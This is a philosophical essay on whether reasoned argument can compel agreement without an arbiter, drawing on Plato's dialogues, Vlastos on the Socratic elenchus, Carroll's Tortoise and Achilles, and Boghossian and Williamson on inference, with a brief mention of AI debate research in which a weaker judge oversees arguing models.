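# Can reasoned argument compel agreement without an external arbiter?

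## What it means to compel agreement, and what counts as an arbiter

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can reach agreement by argument alone, or whether someone or something outside the dispute has to settle it. The problem belongs to the theory of knowledge, but it comes up wherever people who disagree have to go on living together. Lawyers and theologians have therefore worried about it too, and recently so have researchers who want to check the work of AI systems.

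An early version of the question appears in Plato's *Euthyphro* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1914). Socrates asks Euthyphro, a self-declared expert on divine law, what sort of disagreement makes people enemies. If the two of them disagreed about which of two numbers was greater, they would settle it by arithmetic. They would settle a disagreement about size by measuring, and one about weight by using a scale. Socrates suggests that people become enemies when they disagree about right and wrong, noble and disgraceful, and good and bad.

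In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro is prosecuting his father for murder, and his relatives are furious. One of Euthyphro's hired workmen had got drunk and killed a house slave. Euthyphro's father tied the workman up, threw him into a ditch and sent a messenger to Athens to ask a religious adviser what to do. The workman died of hunger and cold before the messenger came back. The relatives say that the father did not kill the man, that it would hardly matter if he had, since the man was a murderer himself, and that it is unholy for a son to prosecute his father. By Euthyphro's account, both sides know roughly who did what to whom, so measuring something would not settle their dispute.

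Socrates soon narrows the point. He says that nobody dares to argue that a wrongdoer should go unpunished, and that people argue instead about who the wrongdoer is, what he did and when. A witness might be able to answer the questions of what he did and when. Disputes about justice therefore differ less sharply from disputes about number than they first appear to, since they usually include some questions that somebody could check as well as some that nobody can.

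Later writers gave different explanations for the disputes that measurement doesn't settle. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), attributed them to people giving different names to whatever pleases or displeases them, so that one man calls cruelty what another calls justice. He thought such names useless as a basis for reasoning. David Hume, in *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy*, limited strict proof to quantity and number and left matters of fact to experience. He considered morality a matter of taste and sentiment, something people feel more than they perceive. Even if either explanation is wrong, Socrates's observation that people stop arguing about weight when somebody brings a scale would largely hold.

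### Three senses of "compel"

When people call an argument compelling, they may mean that it causes belief, or that it is irrational to reject its conclusion. Compelling someone can also mean only making them comply.

Causing belief is a matter of psychology. Descartes thought that a person who sees something with perfect clarity cannot help believing it. Paul (2024), in *The Rational Force of Clarity*, gives the example that the sum of 1, 2 and 3 equals their product. A reader may have no view about this at first, but cannot seriously doubt it after working out that both are 6. The effect lasts only while the reader has the steps in mind. Descartes allowed that the same person could doubt the claim before or afterwards.

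Whether refusing to agree is irrational depends on what a person ought to believe, given the reasons in front of them. Commentators disagree about how Descartes related this to what a person is able to doubt. Charles Larmore reads him as describing only how minds work, without claiming that the belief is justified. Paul argues that Descartes made both claims and used one to explain the other, holding that people cannot doubt what they see clearly because they have no reason to doubt it. Part of the evidence is a passage about an unbeliever whom bad arguments win over to Christian doctrines that remain obscure to him. Descartes took the doctrines to be true but still called the man's belief a sin, because he had not used his reason properly. This seems hard to reconcile with Larmore's reading. It also shows that the two senses of compelling agreement are distinct, since here an argument causes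 belief in someone who ought not to have accepted it.

An argument can also fail to persuade people who cannot answer it. George Berkeley argued that the qualities we perceive exist only in minds, and Hume wrote of his arguments that "they admit of no answer and produce no conviction." Readers could not find the mistake, but they still believed that objects such as tables exist outside the mind. It is not obvious that they were irrational, since a reader who cannot find the flaw in an argument for an incredible conclusion may reasonably suspect that there is one.

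Logic makes this sense of "compel" more precise. A premise is a claim that an argument starts from. An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when all its premises are true. Anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument but denies its conclusion is therefore inconsistent, though a person who dislikes the conclusion can always give up a premise.

Even someone with no such way out may not much mind being called irrational. Schmidtz (2002), in *Robert Nozick*, quotes Nozick's complaint that philosophers treat argument as a way of forcing people to believe things, when the only penalty they can impose is that label. Someone willing to accept it can "skip away happily maintaining his previous belief." Nozick then imagines arguments so powerful that they set up reverberations in the brain, and anyone who refuses the conclusion dies. Such an argument would produce agreement because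 only those who accepted it would survive, but it would work just as well if its conclusion were false.

Accepting a claim as true, as opposed to saying so or obeying, is usually called assent. Threats can make people obey, and often make them say the words. The classic treatment of whether force can also produce assent is John Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), which argued that governments have no business enforcing religion. A magistrate can take a man's property, imprison him or torture him, but Locke thought that none of this could change what the man judged to be true. "It is one thing to persuade, another to command," he wrote. Hobbes wanted a far stronger state but drew the same line. In Part III of *Leviathan*, he wrote that subjects owe their sovereign obedience in what they do and profess, but that inward belief is not voluntary and laws do not produce it.

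Locke was probably too confident that rulers who use force get only outward conformity. A government that controls the schools and the printing presses can strongly influence what the next generation believes without torturing anyone. He may have partly recognized this, because in his next argument he grants, for the sake of discussion, that penalties can change minds.

### Agreement and truth

Locke supposes that rulers can convert their subjects, and that every ruler converts his own to the religion of his court. Rulers disagree about religion as much as they do about everything else, so their countries would disagree too. Locke assumes there is only one true religion, so at most one country would have it, and people's salvation would depend on where they were born.

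People can agree on something false. Hobbes gives the example of a column of figures, whose total is not correct just because many people have approved it. If ten clerks all forget to carry the same digit, they will agree on the wrong total.

Locke's case shows that one party to a controversy may understand the matter and still fail to convince the others, so disagreement does not prove that nobody has found the answer. Hobbes reasoned otherwise in *The Elements of Law* (1640). He held that true knowledge breeds no controversy, and concluded from the continuing controversies about law and politics that earlier writers had not understood their subject.

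In some subjects, agreement might still be more than a sign of truth. Perhaps what is right just is whatever everyone would accept. Euthyphro similarly defines the holy as what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro chooses the first, and his definition fails, because if the gods agree in response to a thing's holiness, their agreement cannot also be what makes it holy. If he had chosen the second, the gods would have had no reason, or at least none to do with holiness, for agreeing on one thing over another.

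A method for ending disputes can succeed or fail at getting the parties to agree, and separately at getting them to agree on something true.

### Four kinds of arbiter

An arbiter is anything outside the disputants' own arguing that settles the dispute. It can be a person, an institution, a procedure, or a fact.

The most familiar kind of arbiter is an authority whose verdict binds. *Raz and argument from authority part one* (2013), a discussion of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, gives the example of a man who needs quiet in the evenings to work and another who needs to play music to unwind. They can't settle the dispute themselves, so they agree to take it to an arbitrator and do whatever she decides. She weighs the reasons on both sides and rules. The loser then has to turn the music down, or put up with it, even if he still thinks she got it wrong.

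A judge who can be persuaded differs from an arbitrator whose ruling binds, though the same person is often both. The arbitrator in the music dispute listens to reasons before she binds anybody. But someone can also listen to two sides and come to believe one of them without either side having promised to obey, as a reader does with two opposing books. The outcome then depends on what the judge comes to believe, which the arguers can influence. When Euthyphro says that he will prove his case to the court if only the judges will listen, Socrates replies that they will listen if they find him a good speaker, without mentioning whether he is right.

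When anyone can check a claim by following a procedure, it should not matter who made the claim. Two people who disagree about a total can each redo the sum and compare their working. Hobbes warned that even the ablest and most practised people get sums wrong, but he also asked who could be so stupid as to make a mistake in geometry and persist in it after someone had pointed it out. Such a procedure tends to produce belief as well as make refusal irrational, but both parties have to accept it and mean the same things by their terms. Euthyphro and his relatives have no such procedure for deciding whether leaving a man in a ditch is murder.

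The last possible arbiter is the observable world. Weighing something also involves a procedure, but nobody can work out the answer from the procedure alone. They have to put the thing on the scale and look. Hume held that people generally settle questions of fact by experience, but he described one that experience cannot settle, which is whether outside objects cause our perceptions and resemble them. He argued that perceptions are all anyone ever has to go on, so nobody can compare a perception with its object.

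### The umpire in the *Protagoras*

If the arbiter is a person, someone has to choose one, and Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924) contains an argument that no choice is any good. Socrates wants to proceed by short questions and answers, but Protagoras, the most famous of the sophists, who taught argument and public speaking for a living, wants to make speeches. When Socrates gets up to leave, their host Callias holds him back, and another sophist, Hippias, wins applause by proposing that the two choose an umpire to keep their speeches to a reasonable length.

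Socrates objects that an umpire would have to be the speakers' inferior, equal or superior. It would be wrong for an inferior to oversee his betters. An equal would be pointless because he would only do what they would do themselves. And they cannot find a superior, he says, because nobody is wiser than Protagoras, and it would insult Protagoras to appoint someone and pretend that person was wiser.

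Socrates' argument against an umpire is rather weak if the umpire only keeps time, since he need not be wiser than Protagoras to notice that Protagoras has been talking for a long time. The argument is stronger if the umpire must rule on who is right, but it still has gaps. An equal with no stake in the result can be very useful to two people who are deadlocked. The lack of a superior may reflect only who was in the house that day, and Socrates is very likely flattering Protagoras anyway. The objection to an inferior is the most interesting because it assumes that judging an argument takes as much ability as making one. Judging often takes less, since many people can follow a proof that they could never have found.

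AI researchers who work on debate are betting that this holds quite widely. In debate, two language models (AI systems that learn from text and respond in ordinary language) argue against each other, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. This judge is the inferior umpire whom Socrates ruled out. The researchers choose one on purpose because they want a method that would still work if no abler judge existed.

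Socrates proposes that the whole company supervise the discussion instead of an umpire. Protagoras will ask questions first, for as long as he likes, and then take his turn at answering briefly. Protagoras agrees, "though very unwilling", because everyone in the room wants him to, so his agreement is little more than compliance. The arrangement keeps the conversation going, but the company does not always judge arguments carefully. When Protagoras opens by claiming that the poet Simonides contradicts himself, many of the listeners roar their approval before anyone has examined the claim. Socrates says that he felt as if a good boxer had hit him, and he turns to a friend from the poet's home town to gain time to think.

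Hobbes held that in any dispute, the parties must agree to treat the reasoning of some arbitrator or judge as right reason and accept the decision, or else they will come to blows or leave the matter undecided.

Plato's Socrates mostly tries to do without an arbiter. He uses the elenchus, a cross-examination in which he refutes people from other things they themselves believe. He wants the assent of the person answering him, whatever the audience may think.

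## Socratic cross-examination: refuting people from their own beliefs

Socrates questions one person at a time. In one of Plato's short dialogues, a boy named Charmides says that sound-mindedness, a Greek virtue somewhere between self-control and good sense, is restraint. Under Socrates' questioning, he agrees that sound-mindedness is always a fine thing, then admits that restraint sometimes is not. If both are true, sound-mindedness cannot be the same as restraint, and Charmides drops the idea.

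Most recent writers on the elenchus start from *The Socratic Elenchus* (1983), an article by Gregory Vlastos, a scholar of Greek philosophy. *Socratic Philosophizing*, a survey of this literature, sets out the pattern Vlastos found. The answerer states a thesis, *p*, as his own belief. Socrates gets him to accept further claims, *q* and *r*, usually without arguing for them. Socrates then argues that *q* and *r* together entail that *p* is false, the answerer agrees that they do, and Socrates declares *p* false. The answerer has accepted every premise himself, so he cannot complain that Socrates relies on an authority he rejects.

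Socrates usually insists that people say what they really believe, and he gets angry when Protagoras offers to grant a point just to keep the discussion moving. Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher*, found this insistence surprising, because a set of claims is inconsistent whether or not anybody believes it. Vlastos thought Socrates insisted on it because he wanted to find out both how everyone should live and whether the person he was questioning lived that way. Another, simpler reason is that a contradiction puts pressure only on someone who holds all the beliefs that produce it.

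### Polus as the only witness

Socrates makes his largest claims for the method in Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1925), where he tries to convince Polus that doing wrong is worse than suffering it. Polus, a pupil of the orator Gorgias, thinks this absurd and brings up Archelaus, ruler of Macedonia. Archelaus got his uncle and cousin drunk, drove them away by night and murdered them. Then he drowned his seven-year-old brother in a well and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose. Nobody punished Archelaus, and Polus thinks he is obviously happy.

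Socrates replies that Polus is arguing as people do in the law courts, where one side tries to win by producing more respectable witnesses than the other. He grants that nearly everyone in Athens would side with Polus, but he considers this kind of refutation worthless for getting at the truth, because a man can lose to a crowd of false witnesses. He says he will have achieved nothing unless he can produce Polus himself as his one witness. When Polus tells him to ask anyone in the room, Socrates answers that he is no politician, and that people laughed at him the year before when he had to put a question to the vote in the Council and didn't know the procedure. He says he only knows how to take the vote of the person he is arguing with.

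One hostile witness can be more useful than many friendly ones. Polus has every reason to resist, so if he gives in, he is probably not just being agreeable. Socrates also claims that Polus and everyone else already believe that doing wrong is worse than suffering it, and he can hardly show this about Polus except through Polus's own answers. But one man's assent is not obviously better evidence than a crowd's that doing wrong really is worse, since Polus can be wrong about who is happy just as a thousand people can.

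In Plato's *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, 1930), Socrates gives a more practical reason for working this way. The sophist Thrasymachus has claimed that the unjust live better than the just. Socrates could answer with a speech listing the advantages of justice, and Thrasymachus could reply with a speech of his own, but they would then need judges to count and measure the goods on each list. If they go by what each admits to the other, Socrates says, they will be "both judges and pleaders." They would then not have to search for an umpire, which he dismisses as hopeless in the *Protagoras*.

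Each admission in effect settles a small point, and if the two sides make enough of them, an outsider has nothing left to decide. This works only while both keep making admissions. Also, Glaucon, a friend of Socrates, chooses question and answer over speeches. Nobody asks Thrasymachus which he prefers, and he soon complains that Socrates does not let him speak freely.

### The refutation of Polus

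Polus holds that suffering wrong is worse, or "more evil" in Lamb's translation, than doing it, but that doing wrong is "fouler", which translates a Greek word for both the ugly and the shameful. He sees no conflict, because he does not think the foul and the evil are the same thing. Plato has Socrates argue against him as follows.

1. Doing wrong is fouler than suffering it.
2. People call things fair, whether bodies, colours, music or laws, because they are beneficial, or pleasant, or both.
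3. People call things foul for the opposite reasons, pain and evil.
4. So if one thing is fouler than another, it exceeds the other in pain, in evil or in both.
5. Doing wrong therefore exceeds suffering wrong in pain, in evil or in both.
6. Wrongdoers are not in more pain than their victims.
7. So doing wrong does not exceed suffering it in pain, and cannot exceed it in both.
8. It must exceed it in evil, which is what Polus denied.

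Socrates then asks whether Polus would choose the greater evil over the lesser, and tells him to submit to the argument as he would to a doctor. Polus says he would not choose the greater evil. When Socrates asks whether anybody else would, Polus answers, "I think not, by this argument at least."

In an earlier article, *Was Polus Refuted?* (1967), Vlastos concluded that he was not. He objected that "more painful" leaves open who feels the pain. When Socrates says that beautiful bodies give pleasure, he means that they please the person looking at them. By the same standard, a foul thing should be painful to whoever sees it or thinks about it. But in step 6 Socrates compares the wrongdoer's pain with the victim's and leaves out the onlooker's. Polus could have replied that people find it more distressing to contemplate what Archelaus did than what his victims went through. That would explain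 why doing wrong is fouler without letting Socrates infer that it is more evil.

Step 8 has a similar gap. A murder might be a great evil for the city without being one for the murderer. Socrates needs it to be worse for the murderer, because he goes on to ask Polus which he would choose for himself.

Polus therefore agrees to something the argument does not establish, and a sharper opponent would have escaped refutation. *Socrates and Gregory Vlastos* (1994), a dissertation on the *Gorgias*, argues that Socrates cheats to win people over, whereas Vlastos thought Socrates would never knowingly argue badly. On either view, Polus had good reason to refuse the step he accepted.

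### Which belief has to go

Even without such gaps, the refutation would show only that at least one of *p*, *q* and *r* is false, not which one. Charmides could have kept his definition and decided instead that restraint is always a fine thing.

Callicles, an ambitious young Athenian who takes over from Polus, sees this way out. Plato has him say that Polus accepted step 1 only because he was ashamed to say what he thought. Callicles argues that by nature whatever is more evil is also fouler, and that suffering wrong is both. Doing wrong, he says, is fouler only by convention, which the weak invented to frighten the strong. If Polus had said this, he could have kept his thesis without contradicting himself.

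Socrates nevertheless tells Polus that he has proved his own claim true. Socrates claims to have proved a thesis false when he has shown only that it conflicts with premises he gave no argument for, which Vlastos called "the problem of the elenchus." Vlastos's solution was to credit Socrates with two assumptions that imply a third claim.

- (A) Anyone who has a false moral belief also has, at the same time, true beliefs that entail its negation.
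- (B) Socrates's own moral beliefs are consistent.
- (C) All of Socrates's moral beliefs are true.

(C) follows from (A) and (B). If one of Socrates's moral beliefs were false, then by (A) he would also hold true beliefs entailing its negation. His beliefs would then be inconsistent, which contradicts (B).

If (A) is true, it matters little which premise an opponent withdraws. Callicles can take back what Polus conceded, but he will have other beliefs that lead to the same conclusion, and Socrates can look for them. This fits Socrates's warning that unless Callicles can refute him, Callicles will disagree with himself all his life.

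The only evidence for (A) is that Socrates's arguments have always turned out this way. Plato has him say that reasons of "steel and adamant" hold his conclusion in place, then immediately add that he does not know how the matter stands, but that nobody he has met could deny the conclusion without looking ridiculous.

Richard Kraut replied to Vlastos that there was no problem to solve. Every argument starts from premises that nobody has argued for, and if they seem true and nobody gives a good reason to doubt them, Socrates is entitled to call the result a proof. Kraut also thought it would be arrogant of Socrates to believe (A), because Socrates had a limited number of arguments and an opponent could keep asking him to start again from new premises.

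Vlastos conceded that only the *Gorgias* contains evidence for (A), and that in earlier dialogues Socrates picks premises so reasonable, and so entrenched in the other person's thinking, that he sees little risk of anyone going back on them. Most successful arguments probably work this way, but the method then depends on opponents not being too stubborn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* contrasts Vlastos's view with that of Hugh Benson, who thought the elenchus may show only that the other person is confused.

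### Beliefs that are consistent and false

Davidson pointed out that making one's beliefs consistent "may as easily reduce as increase our store of knowledge." Polus could have escaped refutation by denying that doing wrong is fouler than suffering it. If that claim is true, denying it would have made his beliefs more consistent but taken him further from the truth. As Potter states in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, Socrates can use consistency as a test of truth only if no consistent set of beliefs can contain a false one.

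Davidson still thought something like (A) was true, because of a theory he developed in other essays, including *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), about how anyone can tell what another person believes. Someone trying to understand a stranger's language has to work from what is going on around the stranger when he speaks. If he says a certain word whenever it rains, the word probably means rain. An interpreter who took nearly everything the stranger said about rain to be false would have no grounds for thinking he was talking about rain. Davidson concluded that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. A false belief will then tend to clash with the many true ones around it, and people who remove the clashes will usually be removing false beliefs.

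Thrasymachus is a good test of both ideas. He says injustice is a matter of good judgement, and Socrates admits that this is harder to answer than the usual position. If Thrasymachus had made the mistake of calling injustice profitable but disgraceful, as Polus and some others do, Socrates could have argued from conventional principles.

Socrates has to try another argument. Thrasymachus agrees that the just man wants to outdo only the unjust, while the unjust man wants to outdo everybody. But a musician tuning a lyre does not try to outdo other musicians, only people who know nothing about music, and doctors are the same. The ignorant try to outdo everyone. The just man therefore resembles the wise and good person, the unjust man resembles the ignorant one, and each is what he resembles. Shorey, the translator, calls this a verbal fallacy, though he accepts the conclusion. "Outdo" means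 taking more than one's share when Socrates applies it to the unjust man, but something more like departing from the correct tuning when he applies it to the musician.

If this is the best Socrates can do, he has not found the true beliefs that Thrasymachus must have according to (A). A defender of (A) can always answer that Thrasymachus does have them and Socrates should keep looking, but then it is hard to see what would count against (A).

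A Thrasymachus with consistent moral beliefs could also use Vlastos's reasoning. By (A), all his moral beliefs would be true, including the ones that contradict Socrates's. If two people with fully consistent moral beliefs contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong without holding any belief that refutes him, so (A) is false. Such a pair is logically possible, though perhaps nobody's moral beliefs are consistent enough to provide an actual example.

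Davidson's version holds up better because it requires only that most beliefs be true. For the same reason, it helps less in a particular dispute, where two people usually disagree about only a few things. A Greek slave owner could be right about nearly everything to do with slaves, including that they feel pain and would rather be free, and still think it acceptable to own them. His true beliefs contradict the false one only if he also thinks that nobody should own anyone who feels pain and would rather be free, and he may not think that.

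### Agreeing without believing

The method also requires people to mean their answers, and in Plato they often do not. Thrasymachus asks what difference it makes whether he believes what he is saying, and Socrates says it makes none. The argument about musicians then leaves Thrasymachus sweating and blushing. He says he has a reply but Socrates would call it a harangue, so he will nod along instead, as people do when old women tell stories. Socrates protests but continues his questioning.

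Callicles does much the same. He says that he has been answering only to oblige Gorgias, and for a while he stops altogether, so Socrates has to answer his own questions. Socrates talks about steel and adamant shortly after this. By the standard he set with Polus, he should have said that he had achieved nothing, because his witness, Callicles, had stopped answering.

Beversluis (2000), in *Cross-Examining Socrates*, takes the side of the people Socrates questions. He describes them as agreeing to one harmless-looking truism after another and realizing too late what they have committed themselves to. He prefers Berkeley's dialogues, where Berkeley's spokesman wants more than grudging agreement and gives his opponent time to check the arguments for mistakes. Beversluis thinks that Socrates persuades almost no one in the early dialogues, and that he is mostly trying to win arguments, despite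 what he says about improving people's souls.

The dialogues are weak evidence of how often cross-examination works on real people, since Plato wrote both the questions and the answers. But Plato admired Socrates and could have had him convince everyone, so he seems to have thought it more realistic for Socrates to sometimes fail.

### Was Callicles persuaded?

Callicles doubts Socrates's conclusion without pointing to a bad premise or a faulty step. He says that Socrates seems to him to be right, though he cannot tell how, "but I share the common feeling; I do not quite believe you." Socrates replies that the love of the Athenian people in Callicles's soul is resisting him, and that Callicles will believe if they go over the same questions more often and better.

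It is unclear why repetition should help if Callicles already sees nothing wrong with the argument. Blackson (2023), in *Believing for Practical Reasons in Plato's Gorgias*, suggests that Callicles is engaged in wishful thinking and enjoys believing that a life of using rhetoric to get what he wants is a good one. Repeated examination would make the belief painful to hold, until the pain outweighed the pleasure and he gave it up. If Blackson is right, Socrates is relying partly on discomfort to persuade him. A skilled enough questioner could presumably use discomfort to make people give up true beliefs as well.

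Most scholars think Socrates fails with Callicles. Kaiser (2017), in *Argumentativ überwunden, aber nicht überzeugt?* (roughly, "defeated in argument but not convinced?"), argues that Callicles is shaken, though not converted. Plato keeps comparing refutation to surgery and punishment, which both hurt when they work. Kaiser therefore reads Callicles's insults as signs of pain, and notes that they tend to come just after Socrates has scored a point. The insults get weaker as the conversation goes on.

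Kaiser's other evidence is that Callicles's position changes. He starts by saying that the strong should rule the weak and satisfy every desire. Later he grants that some pleasures are better than others, and pretends he was joking when he said otherwise. Near the end, Socrates asks whether he should fight to make the Athenians better, as a doctor would, or serve them and tell them what they want to hear. Callicles recommends serving them, although he had earlier despised anything slavish.

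The insults are weak evidence, since people also get angry at opponents they consider dishonest or tedious. The changes of position are better evidence, and suggest that cross-examination can make people give up a view even when they won't admit they have. But Callicles moves from one view that Socrates rejects to another. On Kaiser's reading, the elenchus has some power to make people abandon their beliefs, but much less to make them agree.

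Callicles at least stays to listen. At the start of the *Republic*, Polemarchus and some friends catch up with Socrates and Glaucon, who are walking home from a festival, and Polemarchus tells them that they must either prove stronger than his whole party or stay. Socrates suggests that they might instead persuade the others to let them go. "But could you persuade us," Polemarchus asks, "if we refused to listen?" Glaucon admits that they could not. It is a joke among friends, and Socrates stays, but better arguments would not have helped him against people who refused to listen.

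### The slave and the square

Plato's best case for the method is a geometry lesson in the *Meno*. Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and an area of four square feet. He asks one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry, how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says twice as long. Socrates draws that square, and the boy sees that it contains four of the original squares, so its area is sixteen square feet instead of eight. The boy then tries three feet, which gives nine square feet, and says that he does not know the answer.

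Socrates goes back to the large square made of four small ones and draws a diagonal across each, forming a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a small square into two halves of two square feet each. The tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is eight square feet. The boy agrees that the side they were looking for is the diagonal of the original square. He can point to this line, although he could not have given its length, √8 or about 2.83 feet, as a whole number or a fraction.

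Socrates says that he only asked the boy questions and taught him nothing. This understates his role, since he drew the diagonals and many of his questions invite a yes. But the boy had been just as ready to give wrong answers, and he did not have to trust Socrates about the right one, because he could count the pieces. By counting, he could also tell which belief to give up. When his guess of a four-foot side led to an area of sixteen square feet, he had no reason to save the guess by denying that four fours are sixteen. Polus had no such check when he had to choose between his thesis and his premises.

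Even so, Socrates does not think one lesson is enough. He says the boy's new opinions are like a dream, and will become knowledge if somebody asks him the same things many times and in different ways. He makes nearly the same promise about Callicles, with much less to support it. To explain how the boy could find the answer, Socrates proposes that the soul learned everything before birth and is now recollecting it. Vlastos thought this gave Plato a new way to justify the elenchus. If everyone has the truth in them from birth, a good questioner should always be able to find something in a person's mind that conflicts with his mistakes, as (A) requires. But the boy could follow the geometry lesson just as well without an earlier life to remember, as long as he could count.

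Hannah Arendt, in her essay *What Is Authority?* (1961), argued that after the Athenians put Socrates to death, Plato no longer trusted persuasion to guide people and looked for something that could compel them without violence. He found it in self-evident truth, which forces the mind more strongly than persuasion does. But she thought this force works on only a few people, so Plato needed other means for most of a city's people, and she pointed to his stories about rewards and punishments after death.

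The boy in the *Meno* suggests that argument may compel more people than Arendt's few, at least in geometry. But he had a patient questioner to himself and nothing to lose by being wrong about a square. Socrates tells Polus that he has "not a word to say" to the multitude. The ending of the *Gorgias* also largely fits Arendt's reading. With Callicles still unconvinced, Socrates stops asking questions and tells him a story about judges in the underworld who punish the souls of the unjust.

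## Whether logic alone can force a mind to accept a conclusion

Callicles could find nothing wrong with Socrates's argument but still did not quite believe it. Lewis Carroll, the Oxford mathematician who wrote the *Alice* books, took this resistance to its limit in a comic dialogue, *What the Tortoise said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise asks Achilles to write down two claims and a conclusion from Euclid's geometry.

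- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but says he does not yet accept C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. He challenges Achilles to force him, logically, to accept Z.

In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z. Achilles asks him to accept C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees on condition that Achilles adds it to the list. But the claim that Z follows from A, B and C is another one, D, which the Tortoise might also have failed to see. He grants D as soon as Achilles has written it down. Achilles says that Logic will now take him by the throat and force him to accept Z.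 The Tortoise replies that anything Logic is good enough to tell him is worth writing down, so they add E. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached about a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z, which follows from them. Achilles makes a mistake when he agrees to write down C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. He treats the step from A and B to Z as one more thing for the Tortoise to believe. But drawing a conclusion is something a person does, and someone can keep adding beliefs without ever doing it.

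*What the Tortoise Said to Achilles: Introduction* (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017) reports that nobody replied to Carroll's piece in his lifetime, although a logic puzzle he had published the year before drew immediate responses. Philosophers now regard the piece as a classic.

Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" doesn't show that the Tortoise is being reasonable. He gives no grounds, such as a triangle that breaks the rule, for doubting C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. He also makes the same kind of inference from "if" that Achilles has been begging him to make. He says he need not grant Z until he has granted E, a further claim of the same form as C, and since he has not granted E, he concludes that he need not grant Z.

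Still, the Tortoise never says that Z is false, so he does not contradict himself about the triangle. Logic rules out accepting A and B while denying Z, but it does not make anyone who accepts A and B go on to accept Z.

### Reasoning without checking the rule

If people were entitled to draw a conclusion only after establishing that the step was a good one, the Tortoise's trick would leave them as stuck as Achilles. Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, argues in his half of Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning* that inference cannot work this way.

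In his example, he learns that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall. He sees on the calendar that today is the 20th, so he concludes that she is playing today. This pattern of inference, from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q", is called modus ponens. Suppose he were entitled to his conclusion only because he knew that every inference of this pattern is valid. To apply that knowledge to the concert, he would have to reason that all such inferences are valid, that this is one of them, and that it is therefore valid. But this reasoning also uses modus ponens, so he would already need to be entitled to use that pattern.

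Boghossian concludes that people must be entitled to their most basic inferences without having checked them first, and calls such reasoning "blind but blameless". The validity of an inference cannot be enough to entitle someone to it. For example, if x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2, it follows that xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. This is Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. Someone who drew this conclusion immediately, without having heard of the proof, would be right but not entitled to be so sure.

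### Does the Tortoise understand "if"?

*Epistemic Analyticity* (2003) explains the difference between modus ponens and the leap to Fermat's theorem by appeal to the meanings of words. Boghossian argues that people mean *if* by "if" partly because they treat modus ponens as valid. They never explicitly decided to treat it that way, since they would have needed words like "if" to state the decision, but it shows in how they use the word. Anyone who grasps its meaning is then entitled to infer by the rule without a further premise. On this view, the Tortoise is not disagreeing with Achilles, because he does not mean the same thing by "if".

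If Boghossian is right, this answers the worry that basic logic is an arbitrary choice. It would not get the Tortoise to accept Z, but it would mean that no one else has to persuade him.

It also isn't clear that a word's meaning can justify the rules for using it. Some rules that seem to give a word its meaning lead to contradiction. *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a set of lecture notes on Timothy Williamson's work, gives the example of "true". One might introduce the word by stipulating that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes. But if Sentence 1 is "Sentence 1 is not true", this rule makes it true exactly when it is not true. Boghossian himself allows that having to hold a sentence true in order to mean something by it is very different from the sentence's being true. Schechter and Enoch, in *Meaning and Justification*, argue that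 facts about meaning cannot be the fundamental reason why people are justified in using modus ponens.

Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, argues that a person can understand any sentence without accepting it, even one as safe as "Every vixen is a vixen." He imagines two people who reject that sentence. Peter thinks that "every vixen" implies that there are some vixens, and he believes a conspiracy theory that foxes do not exist. Stephen has a theory of vague words on which some borderline cases make the sentence neither true nor false. Both have published articles on the logic of "every" and insist that they are using the word in its ordinary English sense. They seem to be competent speakers with odd opinions.

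Williamson also has a real example. Vann McGee, a distinguished logician, published what he took to be counterexamples to modus ponens itself. Before the American presidential election of 1980, polls put Ronald Reagan, a Republican, well ahead of Jimmy Carter, a Democrat. John Anderson, another Republican, was a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe two things:

- If a Republican wins, then if it is not Reagan who wins, it will be Anderson.
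- A Republican will win.

Modus ponens then gives the conclusion that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But they had no reason to believe this, because if Reagan lost, Carter would almost certainly win. Most logicians think modus ponens is valid despite the example. Even if they are right, it would be strange to tell McGee that he doesn't know what "if" means.

A defender of Boghossian can reply that Peter, Stephen and McGee are still disposed to agree, and that their theories only suppress this disposition. Williamson answers that such dispositions are often habits, which an expert could gradually lose while still understanding the word.

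Williamson seems right about any single sentence or inference. But the dissenters he describes all have a theory that explains their refusal, and they usually use the disputed word as everyone else does. McGee's example depends on putting one "if" inside another, and nothing suggests he would have trouble with the concert example. It would be much harder to say that someone who never drew any conclusion from any "if" understood the word, just as Davidson's interpreter could not attribute thoughts about rain to a stranger if nearly all of those thoughts were false. So people who share a language must share much of their reasoning, but an ingenious opponent can usually find one step to reject while still speaking the language.

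### Minds that no argument moves

Some writers on AI have asked the Tortoise's question about minds in general. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, claims that for any argument, however convincing it seems to us, some possible mind would not accept it. He gives two arguments for this.

One argument that logic alone cannot force every mind to accept a conclusion relies on counting. If we consider only minds that a trillion bits could specify, there are about two to the trillionth power of them, and a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This argument is suggestive but weak, because the number of chances doesn't matter if the claim cannot be false in any of those cases. For example, "every number divisible by four is even" is true even though it covers infinitely many numbers.

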